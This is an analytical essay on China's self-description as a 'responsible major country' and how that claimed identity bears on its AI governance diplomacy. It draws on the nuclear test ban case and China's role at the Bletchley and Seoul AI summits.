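# China's claim to be a responsible major country and its positions on AI governance

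## What "responsible major country" means and where the phrase came from

"Responsible major country" (*fuzeren daguo*) is the Chinese government's description of itself in world affairs. Its officials have used versions of the phrase since the late 1990s, and since 2023 they have used it to justify China's positions on artificial intelligence. The phrase's most authoritative use on AI came on 17 July 2026, when President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) said that China, "as a responsible major country", is "always committed to providing international public goods relating to AI". In Chinese diplomatic usage, international public goods are things a state provides to benefit all countries, such as training, institutions or open technology.

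Xi then listed what China had provided. The first item was the Global AI Governance Initiative (the 2023 Initiative), a statement of principles he had announced in October 2023. The second was a UN General Assembly resolution on capacity building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and institutions to develop, use and govern AI. The last three were a Chinese action plan on capacity building, a proposal for international cooperation in applying AI, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai whose founding agreement 29 countries had signed the day before.

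Read strictly, Xi's sentence commits China to supplying things. He had discussed domestic safety rules a paragraph earlier without using the phrase, and he named nothing that a responsible major country would refrain from doing. Other officials used the phrase slightly more broadly. Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin used it the next day and listed "security and controllability" among the principles behind China's contribution, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026). A month later, in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun (2026), the ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs, said that a responsible major country "always delivers on its promises". That standard is more demanding because outsiders can check whether a promise has been kept, but Sun illustrated it with almost the same list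 as Xi's.

### From the Asian financial crisis to "major country diplomacy"

Under Mao Zedong, China's leaders saw it as their duty to support revolutionary movements and poor states abroad, and they spent heavily on it. *International Responsibility and China's Foreign Policy*, an essay by Chen from about 2007, reports that foreign aid took 6.9% of the state budget in 1973. Deng Xiaoping reversed this policy from the late 1970s. He held that China's own development would be its real contribution to humankind, and he later told diplomats to keep a low profile.

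Chen dates the government's embrace of the "responsible state" idea to the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. Thailand floated its currency in July 1997, devaluations spread through the region, and China's exporters faced cheaper competitors. China kept its exchange rate steady and sent money to the countries in trouble. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Pro-Active Policies by China in Response to Asian Financial Crisis*, later put the aid at over $4 billion and wrote that the government had held the rate "with a high sense of responsibility" and "at a big price".

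The central bank's governor explained the decision differently at the time. In his January 1998 *Statement by Mr. Dai Xianglong on the stability of the Chinese yuan*, Dai (1998) pointed to a trade surplus of $43 billion, reserves of $139.9 billion and expected growth of over 8%. He added that half of China's exports came from processing imported materials, which exchange rates hardly affected. He mentioned only afterwards that the commitment could also count as a contribution to Asia's stability. The statement shows that the government also had good selfish reasons for the decision that became the founding example of Chinese responsibility. It does not show that the policy required no sacrifice, because a central banker trying to calm markets has an incentive to make defending the currency sound easy, and the crisis deepened after January.

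The best-known foreign contribution to the idea came on 21 September 2005, when the US deputy secretary of state, Robert Zoellick, told an audience in New York that China had already joined the international system and should now become a "responsible stakeholder" in it. Zoellick (2005) argued in *Whither China* that all nations pursue their interests, but responsible stakeholders also see that the system sustains their prosperity, so they work to sustain it. He called on China to stop the theft of intellectual property, explain its defence spending, help restrain the nuclear programmes of North Korea and Iran, and take some responsibility for resolving the humanitarian crisis in Sudan, where it had oil interests. He also asked for changes inside China, including wider elections, judicial reform and an end to the harassment of journalists.

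"Stakeholder" was hard to translate into Chinese. In *Robert Zoellick's Responsible Stakeholder Speech*, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations recalls the interpreters' consternation and how quickly policy circles in both countries took up the term. Scholars dispute how far it changed Chinese thinking. The political scientist Hoo Tiang Boon treats the United States as the main outside source of China's ideas about its role. Yongjin Zhang (2019), reviewing Hoo's *China's Global Identity*, argues that this overstates American influence. The dates support Zhang on at least one point, since the Chinese scholar Xia Liping published "China: A Responsible Great Power" in 2001, four years before Zoellick spoke. Nordin and Smith (2020) report in *China's Rise and "Responsibility" in the 21st Century* that other Chinese writers saw foreign talk of "China's responsibility" as a new version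 of the "China threat" argument, designed to limit China's freedom of action.

Before Xi took power, the government mostly put off taking on larger duties. A 2011 white paper promised that China would take on more responsibility as it grew stronger. In June 2013 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave the first full account of "major country diplomacy with Chinese characteristics" and said that China was now ready to do what others expected of it. Glaser and Szalwinski (2013), in *Major Country Diplomacy with Chinese Characteristics*, saw Wang's offer to provide public goods and take a larger part in global governance as a sign of change. They also noted a tension in the speech. Wang promised to maintain the present international order but also said that it needed reform, without specifying which parts. In November 2014, at a party conference on foreign affairs, Xi made the concept official guidance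 for all of China's diplomacy. *Layering Major-country Diplomacy with Chinese Characteristics* (China-US Focus, 2016) treats that conference as the concept's beginning.

The English translation of the phrase has changed. *Daguo* literally means "big country" and is the ordinary Chinese word for a great power. Nordin and Smith give three English versions of the full phrase: "responsible power", "responsible great power" and "responsible major country". Official translators have settled on the last. Glaser and Szalwinski thought "great power" perhaps described Beijing's aspirations more accurately, and pointed out that Chinese media were still using it in 2013 for relations with the United States and Russia. Xi was then pressing Washington to accept a "new type" of relationship between such countries. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference* describes this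 as a claim to equal standing that the United States never endorsed.

"Major country" is a blander term, with fewer associations of empire and spheres of influence. It is unclear whether anyone chose it for that reason, but some other official translations also make China sound less ambitious. In *What's Lost in Translation*, Mokry compared passages from 91 Chinese speeches and policy documents of 2013–2019 with their official English versions and found differences in more than half of the documents. In 70% of the cases where the meaning itself differed, the Chinese text signalled more ambition at odds with existing international rules. The Chinese text of one 2019 policy paper, for example, called China a *daguo* that had suffered humiliation, while the English called it "a country". Mokry leaves the translators' motives open. The Chinese term in Xi's Shanghai speech puts China in the same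 class as the United States, which readers of the English version may miss.

### What the responsibility consists of

The Chinese word for responsibility, *zeren*, combines a character for duty with one for serving in a position. Nordin and Smith interpret it as an obligation that comes with a post. China's obligations then depend on which post it holds, and Chen says it holds four. As a large developing state, it owes its people a better life. As an ordinary sovereign state, it must keep its treaties. As a great power, it must consider how its policies affect others and meet some of their demands for justice. As one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, it shares a special responsibility for peace.

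Chen puts China's duty to its own people first. Chinese leaders and scholars have often gone further, arguing that governing China well is itself a service to the world, since a fifth of humanity lives there and a collapse would hurt everyone. This argument has some merit, but it makes it very easy for China to count as responsible, because any government would want its economy to grow.

In speeches on AI, officials invoke the two grander positions. Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told a UN meeting in September 2025 that China, as a responsible major country and permanent member of the Security Council, wanted to provide public goods. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) put first the principle of sovereign equality, under which every country, whatever its size or wealth, has a right to develop AI and an equal part in deciding how to govern it. Chinese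 diplomacy pairs this principle with non-interference, the rule that no state may direct another's internal affairs. China's State Council Information Office's *A Global Community of Shared Future* (2023), a white paper published three weeks before the 2023 Initiative, links these ideas directly to the phrase. It presents Xi's vision of world order as proof of China's "sense of duty as a responsible major country", and in the next paragraph places that vision above the "universal values" defined by "a handful of Western countries".

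On this account, China is responsible to other states, especially developing ones, and to humanity in general. The account does not include a responsibility to individuals with a complaint against their own government. Zoellick's stakeholder, by contrast, has a duty to support existing rules and to give its own citizens a government that answers to them.

The two conceptions clashed over Syria. In 2012 China and Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on President Bashar al-Assad to resign, and Britain's foreign secretary, William Hague, said that they would be "held responsible" for the situation. A Chinese assistant foreign minister, Le Yucheng, replied that being responsible meant "saying 'no' to what is wrong". Nordin and Smith conclude from exchanges like this that the two camps agree that responsibility means following rules but disagree about whose rules count. If they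 are right, foreign critics will rarely embarrass China by accusing it of breaking a Western norm, and they have a better chance if they show it breaking one of its own stated rules, such as sovereign equality.

China's position has changed over time, and self-interest has overridden it. In 2005 China endorsed, under strict conditions, the "responsibility to protect", the principle that states may act through the Security Council when a government manifestly fails to protect its people from genocide and similar crimes. The next year it backed limited sanctions on North Korea and Iran. But it had vetoed UN missions in Guatemala in 1997 and Macedonia in 1999 because both countries had ties with Taiwan. Chen, who is sympathetic to Chinese policy, reports the vetoes without excusing them and adds that any state may avoid a responsibility that conflicts with a core interest.

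### The largest developing country

China's government also identifies China as the world's largest developing country. When Chen wrote, the figures supported both identities. China had the fourth-largest economy in the world, but its income per head in 2005 was about $1,700, which ranked 128th. Income per head has since risen several-fold and China has become one of the two leading countries in AI, but its officials still count it as part of the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific.

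The identities often work well together. China can tell poorer governments that it has the means to help them and that it was recently in their position. According to Chen, many of those governments want China to provide investment and aid without the political conditions that Western donors attach, and to support more influence for the UN General Assembly, where they have the majority.

The fit is worse when China has to be either a leader or a fellow member. In June 2026 the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that AI was not "the exclusive domain of major countries", as Xinhua reported in *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). Six weeks later Xi spoke as the head of a major country providing benefits to the rest. These statements do not strictly contradict each other, since a major country can argue for including smaller ones, but they give China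 different roles. In the official English of Xi's speech, states must "help Global South countries" with capacity building. Sun, paraphrasing Xi in August, said "other Global South countries", which includes China in the group being helped, though the added "other" may only be a translator's choice.

China also offers training places to developing countries and asks, on their behalf, for a greater voice and fewer restrictions on technology. In a speech at the UN, Ma warned against "overstretching" national security, a complaint that Chinese diplomats commonly direct at measures such as American export controls on advanced chips. If the US lifted those controls, Chinese companies would benefit long before most of the countries Ma was speaking for.

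Historically, China's identity as a developing country was also an argument for doing less abroad. *Shaping AI's Future*, a study of China's role in AI governance, explains that Deng's low-profile policy rested on the reasoning that a poor country should attend to its own problems first. Foreign critics called the result free-riding. The argument has supporters inside China too. Nordin and Smith describe domestic critics of the Belt and Road Initiative, Xi's programme of infrastructure investment abroad, who fear that the money comes at the expense of China's own poor. A government that claims both identities can take on duties as a major country while citing its developing-country status to decline expensive ones.

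### Who speaks for China, and in what kind of text

Xi announces the large proposals, and other officials then cite them. Premier Li Qiang, who ranks second, proposed WAICO at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. The foreign ministry handles day-to-day diplomacy. Its minister, Wang Yi, addressed the meeting on AI capacity building that China and Zambia hosted at the UN in September 2024, according to Lingua Sinica. Sun, the AI coordinator, also heads the arms control department, which organises treaty negotiations in that field, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry has less power than its visibility suggests. The Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* describes it as "more of an implementer" of foreign policy.

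The diplomats who speak of responsibility often lack the power to change what a Chinese laboratory does, because other agencies hold the technical knowledge and the authority over companies. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI*, Sheehan recommends the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) for talks on mandatory testing of advanced models, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning body) for AI policy in general, and the science ministry for the long-term course of the technology. Such agencies sometimes appear abroad or before foreigners. Officials from the cyberspace and industry authorities took part in a November 2023 press conference on that year's Initiative, as Geopolitechs reported in *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"*. In earlier AI talks with the United States, however, the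 foreign ministry's North American department led and the technical bodies supported it, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

The type of text they produce also matters. A declaration states the principles or intentions of one or more governments. A government that breaks it may damage its reputation, but has no legal duty to comply. The UN General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have one vote each, adopts resolutions, which are only recommendations on matters such as AI. When it adopts one "by consensus", no member has insisted on a vote, though some may still dislike the text. The Security Council, by contrast, can take decisions that bind all members. A treaty creates duties under international law for the states that consent to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it.

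Chen makes a related distinction between legal obligations and political responsibility, which a state exercises at its own discretion where no law applies. China does take on legal obligations, and by Chen's count it had joined 267 multilateral treaties or similar agreements by the end of 2004. But the achievements Xi listed in Shanghai are mostly political, and none of the five is a treaty on what China itself may build or do with AI. The 2023 Initiative, the action plan and the cooperation proposal are China's own announcements, and the UN resolution is a recommendation. Only WAICO is based on an agreement among states, and agreements that set up organisations mainly cover membership, internal bodies and funding.

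## How a claimed identity can shape or bind a state

Most of what Xi listed in Shanghai creates no legal duty for China, so if calling itself responsible changes what the country does about AI, it must do so by some means other than law. Constructivism, one of the main schools of thought in international relations, offers one explanation of how. Constructivists hold that states act partly on an idea of who they are, which they form in their dealings with one another. Rationalists think that governments know what they want and choose whatever gets them most of it. The theorists James March and Johan Olsen called these two ways of deciding the "logic of appropriateness", in which officials ask what a country like theirs does in such a situation, and the "logic of consequentiality", in which they ask what an action will bring them.

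Governments probably engage in performance and also face constraint, so it is more useful to ask when a claimed identity changes what they do. Performance means using an identity to win approval while acting as the state would have acted anyway. Constraint means that the identity leads a state to do, or refrain from, something its other interests would have decided differently. Neither depends on whether officials are sincere, since they may believe in a responsibility that never requires a sacrifice from their country, or cynically make a promise that later restricts their government. In both cases the government usually wants recognition, which means that other states accept that the country is what it says it is.

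### Four routes from identity to behaviour

The simplest way a claimed identity can shape a state is for its officials to believe it. Officials who have heard for 25 years that China is a responsible major country may come to think that such a country obviously does certain things. Chinese scholars already write this way about AI. *Shaping AI's Future* reports a general consensus among them that a "responsible global power" should be more active in governing the technology. If officials share this belief, one would expect China to take the same positions in closed meetings as in public ones, and to hold its own companies to the standards it recommends to others. The reported consensus is limited, though, because scholars can agree that China should be more active without agreeing on any limits it should accept.

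Belief is also hard to detect. Krebs and Jackson (2007), in *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms*, argue that persuasion is a problematic concept for political scientists, both theoretically and methodologically. A diplomat who was persuaded by foreigners may give the same speech as one who finds it useful to agree with them.

Seeking status requires less change in a state's beliefs. *Status Seekers* (Larson and Shevchenko, 2010) draws on social identity theory from psychology, which holds that groups want a distinctive and positive identity. It argues that the repression at Tiananmen Square in 1989 badly damaged China's standing as a great power, and that restoring this standing became a goal of foreign policy. Yong Deng's *China's Struggle for Status* (2008) also puts rank near the centre of Chinese diplomacy. Larson and Shevchenko's *Quest for Status* describes three ways in which China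 and Russia have pursued recognition: emulating the leading countries to join their circle, competing with them on their own terms, and creatively finding some other quality on which they rank well.

In AI, emulation would mean joining Western-led summits and adopting similar safety commitments, and competition would mean racing to build the best models. Creativity would mean promoting a different measure of leadership, such as help for developing countries. A government seeking status wants credit, so China will probably favour initiatives that carry its name or meet in its cities. It may also give up a lot for them, so seeking status could really constrain it. But rank is relative, so two governments that both want to lead may found rival institutions when a shared one would work better.

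*Social States*, by the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, examines how taking part in international security institutions affected Chinese officials between 1980 and 2000. One mechanism it tests is social influence, in which a government responds to praise and shame from a group whose opinion it values. Officials want approval and dislike condemnation even when neither affects trade, aid or security, so they may give way without changing their minds. If this mechanism operates in AI diplomacy, China should give way late in a negotiation, when holding out would leave it nearly alone. It should also give way more readily when the critics include developing countries, which it claims to speak for, than when they are all Western governments.

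Rhetorical entrapment can work even on a government that never meant what it said. Schimmelfennig developed the idea in *The Community Trap* (2001) to explain why the European Union committed itself to admitting the countries of Central and Eastern Europe. Initially, only three of the twelve members, Britain, Denmark and Germany, wanted an early and firm commitment. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland feared losing subsidies to poorer newcomers, and France feared a shift of influence towards Germany. By various estimates, the common budget would have had to grow by between a fifth and two-thirds if spending rules stayed the same. The applicants had little bargaining power because most of them did 40–65% of their trade with the EU, while their region accounted for no more than about 5% of the members' external trade.

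For decades, EU members had justified integration as the project of a community of all Europe's liberal democracies. The applicants and their supporters pointed out that refusing them would contradict those declarations and the treatment of earlier candidates. Most of the reluctant governments still had the same interests, but they could not openly oppose enlargement without damaging their credibility as members. In 1998 the EU opened formal negotiations with five of the applicants.

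According to Schimmelfennig, shaming of this kind works only if the government has already declared its support for the standard, whether it believed in the standard or merely found it useful. The government will then try to escape, perhaps by playing the standard down, reinterpreting it, denying that it applies or appealing to a competing value. Escape is harder when the standard is clear and when the government must avoid appearing to use principles cynically. Krebs and Jackson treat this as a form of coercion, in which a speaker may give in without being persuaded. The Loop's *The geopolitical turn in enlargement discourse*, on recent EU enlargement, adds that the trap deepens commitment among those already inclined to agree but does not convert sceptics.

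On this theory, foreign governments will have the most influence on China when they quote its own texts. For example, if WAICO, China's own new organisation, starts to draw work away from the UN, they can quote China's insistence that AI rules be made in the UN. The pressure on China to live up to its words is probably weaker than the pressure on EU members was. EU members belonged to a close community with an agreed idea of what membership required, while the states that listen to China's speeches on AI share nothing so definite.

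### The case that it is performance, or plain interest

Shogo Suzuki's work on UN peacekeeping presents China and Japan as seeking acceptance as "legitimate" great powers. On this view, a government acts out the identity for an audience, and the audience's standards determine what the government has to do. Suzuki does not think that everything about the identity is calculated. In *The importance of 'Othering' in China's national identity* (2007), he connects China's hostile image of Japan with its efforts to regain moral legitimacy in a world dominated by the West, but insists that history is more than a tool for politicians.

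Research on weak institutions supports a more cynical version of the performance view. Mantilla's *Deflective Cooperation* uses Cold War arms control talks to explain why states set up bodies that seem to exist for show. Mantilla argues that when governments face pressure to create an institution but continue to disagree about whether it is worth having, they settle on a face-saving compromise. If China's AI diplomacy is this kind of performance, China should readily support declarations and meetings, prefer bodies that cannot inspect anyone, and say little when a proposal would limit its own laboratories or army.

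The interest account explains China's positions without referring to identity. According to *Shaping AI's Future*, China seeks a leading role because it needs to regulate AI at home and wants the power to set norms and agendas abroad. China has found it hard to reshape older institutions such as the International Monetary Fund, whose rules are decades old, but the rules for AI are not yet settled. On this account, China would take the same positions if it had never called itself a "responsible major country", and it would drop them when its interests changed. One possible test is Chinese companies' practice of releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A government acting purely from interest would stop supporting this practice once keeping the models closed served its interests better.

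This account fits easily with the view that the identity is a performance, since a government can do what suits it and use the identity to make that look generous. It is harder to reconcile with the view that the identity constrains China, which requires a case where China acted against its interests. The best-studied candidate is from the 1990s.

### China and the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. States negotiated it in Geneva between January 1994 and August 1996, and the UN General Assembly approved the text by 158 votes to 3. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs records that China signed second, after the United States. Arnett, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, called China's acceptance a watershed in its arms control policy.

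On 5 October 1993, the day of one of its own nuclear tests, China set itself a deadline by declaring that it would work to conclude a treaty "no later than 1996". It kept testing once or twice a year during the talks. The United States and Russia had stopped, and France broke its moratorium with a last series of six tests in 1995–96. TIME's *No More Nukes* (1996) reported that China carried out another underground test in late July 1996 and pledged to join the moratorium. It was the last of the five recognised nuclear powers to do so.

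China had carried out far fewer nuclear tests than the United States or the Soviet Union, so it had less data for designing and maintaining warheads without further testing, and a test ban would make that gap hard to close. In Johnston's account in *Social States*, as summarised in a review by Ambrosetti (2010), the military lost out because it wanted to complete its nuclear programme. Diplomats looked for compromises that would spare China condemnation and preserve its image as a "responsible" great power. Non-Western states had also condemned the 1993–96 tests, and in Johnston's account this mattered a great deal. The book draws on more than 120 interviews that Johnston conducted from the later 1990s with Chinese officials and specialists and with practitioners from North America, Japan and Singapore.

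The diplomats could prevail because they had gained influence at home. After China joined the Geneva disarmament conference around 1980, its foreign ministry built up a group of arms control experts, partly by copying how other members organised theirs. Ambrosetti explains that as negotiations became faster and more technical, these experts took the lead in coordinating policy between ministries, despite rivalry with the army and the nuclear weapons specialists. China's AI diplomats have no comparable position, so foreign praise or shame may reach them without reaching those who could change China's AI policy.

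CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, the summary of a report from a Stanford University security centre, is sympathetic to the Chinese delegation and gives image a smaller role. It says that China suspended testing partly to assure others that it would sign the treaty and partly to show that it was adapting to a world trend towards cooperation. But it also mentions China's need for a peaceful environment in which to develop its economy, and the "effective nuclear force" it already had. Those circumstances would have made it easier for China to stop testing.

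China signed the treaty even though, CISAC reports, it was not entirely satisfied with the final draft. It had feared that other countries would abuse on-site inspections and held out for limits on them. According to the Indian think tank CAPSS (2026), China's disarmament ambassador, Sha Zukang, complained that the treaty did not commit nuclear powers to never using nuclear weapons first.

Ambrosetti objects to the sharp line Johnston draws between material power and concern for reputation. Officials with good reputations abroad may more easily get money and authority at home, so avoiding shame can be a way of gaining power. Power may also have been behind the disapproval, if strong states helped to organise it through their dealings with weaker ones. The Japan Times' *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999), an opinion article, gives more concrete reasons for signing, including Japanese aid.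 It mentions a press report that the US defence secretary, William Perry, had offered China technology for simulating tests by computer if it signed. Such a deal would make signing a much smaller sacrifice, but a columnist's recollection of a newspaper report is weak evidence that it happened.

The timing is a more serious problem for Johnston's argument. China kept testing through three years of criticism and stopped when the treaty was almost finished. This looks like a government completing its most urgent work and then taking credit for stopping. The timing also fits social influence, because the pressure was greatest at the end, when refusing the treaty would have left China alongside India and very few others.

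Shame has also failed to move China in other cases, as Johnston acknowledges. China refused to join the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, and it has resisted appeals over human rights. In 1996, however, it accepted stricter manufacturing standards for mines in an older agreement, at some cost to the army's profitable mine sales. Ambrosetti suggests that the Ottawa campaign lacked force because activist groups drove it from outside normal diplomacy. If so, disapproval influences China mainly when it comes from governments in a forum that China accepts. But one could explain away any failure of shame by saying that it came from the wrong critics.

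China has signed the test ban treaty but never ratified it. As NTI's *Nuclear Testing* explains, the treaty takes effect only when 44 listed states with significant nuclear technology have all signed and ratified it. The United States has also signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China was among the governments that insisted on this rule, while India proposed that 65 ratifications should be enough. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* blames China's stubbornness more than India for keeping the treaty out of force. In 2010 Pacific Forum's *Strategizing Test Ban Diplomacy* urged China to pledge publicly that it would ratify as soon as the United States had. Such a pledge would have required little of China and removed a convenient excuse.

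Because the treaty is not in force, on-site inspections are not yet available to investigate a suspected test. In February 2026 a senior US official accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China called "entirely without basis". *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) reviews the evidence. The treaty's monitoring network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, more than 100 kilometres from China's test site. The Norwegian institute NORSAR estimated that they were equivalent to 3–15 tonnes of TNT, while the network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. NORSAR could not rule out small earthquakes, and nobody has reported finding the radioactive traces that would prove a test. An on-site inspection might settle whether China carried one out.

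As far as anyone has established, China has kept a promise that does not yet fully bind it in law. On this record, Johnston's reading seems to me most convincing about the date. Concern for its image helps explain why China stopped testing in 1996, when its weapons designers wanted to continue. It is much harder to know whether, without that concern, China would have stopped a few years later for reasons of its own.

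### Five tests for telling performance from constraint

A single act seldom decides between the two readings, because both often lead one to expect it. Probability theory gives a simple way to put this. Evidence should shift someone's odds between two explanations by the ratio of how likely each makes that evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if constraint) / P(evidence if performance)

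Suppose, using invented numbers, that China is 95% likely to give a speech offering AI training to poorer countries if the identity constrains it, and 90% likely if the identity is performance. The speech would multiply the odds of constraint by only about 1.06, so it should barely change anyone's mind. If China were 20% likely to open its military AI systems to foreign inspection under constraint and 2% likely under performance, doing so would multiply those odds by ten. The useful evidence is behaviour that would be surprising if the identity were only performance. The test ban case and the theory of entrapment suggest five questions for finding it.

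The most important question is whether China gave up something it would otherwise have kept. In 1996, its nuclear weapons programme had to stop testing. Spending on a conference or a training course also counts, but a government may gain influence or sales in return. Governments also misstate what they have given up, as the two official accounts of the yuan in 1998 showed, so it helps to identify who inside the state lost out and whether they resisted.

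A promise is precise if outsiders could tell when it was broken. "No nuclear explosions" is about as precise as diplomacy gets, but the dispute over June 2020 shows that even a clear rule is hard to enforce when violations may be too small to detect. A promise to "attach importance" to safety is compatible with almost any conduct. Governments often need vague wording to reach agreement, so it does not prove bad faith, but it makes it hard for critics to show that a promise was broken.

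The test of consistency comes from Schimmelfennig's work. A government that takes the same position across forums and years, even after it becomes awkward, is easier to hold to that position and has more credibility to lose by abandoning it. Consistency alone proves little, because a position can be convenient for decades. A change of position can also be reasonable when the technology changes, so the reasons a government gives for it matter.

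The conduct test is whether China's actions match its words. For AI, this depends much more on regulators, companies and the armed forces than on diplomats. The record needs careful reading. On the nuclear test ban, for example, China has apparently refrained from testing but has not ratified the treaty. Matching conduct is also weak evidence that the claimed identity influenced the government if it had planned to act that way anyway, so the conduct test works best together with the cost test.

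The last test is whether a state changes its behaviour when critics expose a gap between its words and deeds. This comes closest to an experiment, because one can compare behaviour before and after the criticism. A state may change course, offer a reason or deny the charge, but only a change of course is strong evidence that its claimed identity constrains it. China's denial over the 2020 test suggests that it does not want others to see it as a violator, but it could have issued the same denial simply to deprive the United States of a reason to resume testing.

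A promise that scores low because it demands little of a government when it is made can still bind that government later. The 1993 declaration required almost nothing of China at the time, and it probably softened criticism of the nuclear test China carried out that day. It also gave other governments a date to hold China to. By 1996 every further test brought China closer to breaking its word, and the promise had become hard to abandon. The same may happen with the moratorium. After India and Pakistan tested in 1998, Bunn asked in *The Status of Norms Against Nuclear Testing* whether the world would condemn a new test as though a ban were already in force. If so, a government that tests would be condemned for breaking a rule it never ratified. A recent AI pledge may therefore score low only because nothing has yet made it inconvenient.

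These tests are limited because nobody can observe what China would have done without the identity, and China's internal debates are much less open than those of the EU governments that Schimmelfennig studied. Johnston had to wait for interviews, and no comparable body of interviews exists for AI decisions from the past three years. Other powers would also fail some of these tests. The United States has not ratified the nuclear test ban either, and Osugi notes that in October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear testing to begin "on an equal basis" with other countries. Failing one of these tests therefore counts against China's claim to be responsible, but does not show that China is less responsible than its rivals.

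## China at Bletchley and the later AI summits

Governments held four large summits on AI between November 2023 and February 2026, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. China sent officials to all of them and agreed to the main text at three. The hosts held the summits outside the UN and chose whom to invite, so China attended as a guest, and others could raise or lower its standing. The resulting texts are not legally binding, and the one China did not sign is more informative than the others.

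### The invitation to Bletchley

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted the Bletchley summit to deal with "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. His predecessor, Liz Truss, urged him to withdraw China's invitation. Critics likened the government's stance to appeasement, Forrest and Devlin reported in *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (2023). Truss argued that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control, and reminded Sunak that Britain had decided in 2020 to remove Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks, according to *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*.

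Sunak answered that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers, as Henshall (2023) reported in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*. This gave China a limited kind of recognition, because the argument depended on China's power and would have applied equally to a country Sunak thought dangerous.

Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation and shared the opening stage on 1 November with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Reuters reported Wu as saying that countries of any size had "equal rights to develop and use AI". He also called for a testing and assessment system, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Henshall that Wu's remark about equal rights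 alluded to American export controls on chips, tightened two weeks earlier. Wu also defended the open release of AI models, from which China benefits. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reported that the delegation promoted the 2023 Initiative, then two weeks old, and asked for more representation of developing countries.

China presented both of its identities around the time of the summit. The state broadcaster CGTN (2023) explained China's aims there "as a developing country". Ten days later China's ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, wrote in The Times that China was setting out its vision "as an advanced AI power". Zheng's *We will work with global community on AI* (2023) opens with the size of China's AI industry, which was worth over 500 billion yuan in 2022.

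On the second day, Britain held a smaller session on safety testing. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, but not China or any Chinese company. The participants agreed that governments should work with other governments that had "aligned interests" to ensure that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after release.

Reporters noticed China's absence, and Britain declined to explain it. On 3 November China's science ministry announced that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting the previous day. The Japan Times (2023) noted that Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants and that China was missing from the official photograph. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the organisers had invited China only to the ministers' meeting, which would reconcile the two accounts.

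### What the Bletchley Declaration asked of China

The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, agreed to the declaration on the first day. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, mainly because people may misuse the models or developers may fail to keep them aligned with human intent. Both problems are harder to manage because nobody fully understands what the models can do. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Because China agreed to this warning, other governments can quote it if China ever dismisses catastrophic risk as a Western preoccupation.

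Much of the remaining text suited China. The signatories promised to cooperate "through existing international fora", which includes the UN but does not name it as the place for making rules. They supported capacity building in developing countries and accepted that national policies might differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which leaves each government to decide what safety requires at home. The declaration also uses the phrase "for good and for all" twice. The same phrase appears in the title of the capacity-building plan that China issued in September 2024, as given in *China's Approach to AI Development and Governance* (Ren, 2025), but the match does not establish who borrowed from whom.

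China also accepted language that suited it less, including references to human rights, privacy and transparency. Sihao Huang, a researcher at Oxford, told Henshall that China's use of computer vision for surveillance at home may conflict with values it endorses in international agreements. But the signatories affirmed only that such matters needed attention, so the declaration contains no specific rule that critics could accuse China of breaking.

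Signing the declaration obliged China to do very little. The governments resolved to keep cooperating, support a network of safety research and meet again in 2024. The closest they came to a domestic commitment was an agenda of "building respective risk-based policies", which was to include tools for safety testing, with collaboration "as appropriate". The signatories said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but did not say that anyone must give a model to an outside examiner. CSIS therefore overstates the declaration when it describes it as calling on developers to submit frontier models for testing.

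China also benefited from attending. According to *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023), all the countries present welcomed a scientific report on frontier AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report's advisory panel would include representatives of participating countries. The summary also mentions the 2023 Initiative by name, alongside other countries' proposals.

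### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The Seoul summit of 21–22 May 2024 had the same two tiers as Bletchley. Leaders met online on the first day and issued the Seoul Declaration, with an annex on cooperation between AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models. The signatories were the same ten countries, plus the EU, that had joined the testing session at Bletchley. China was not invited to the leaders' meeting, so its absence from the signatories does not mean it refused to sign.

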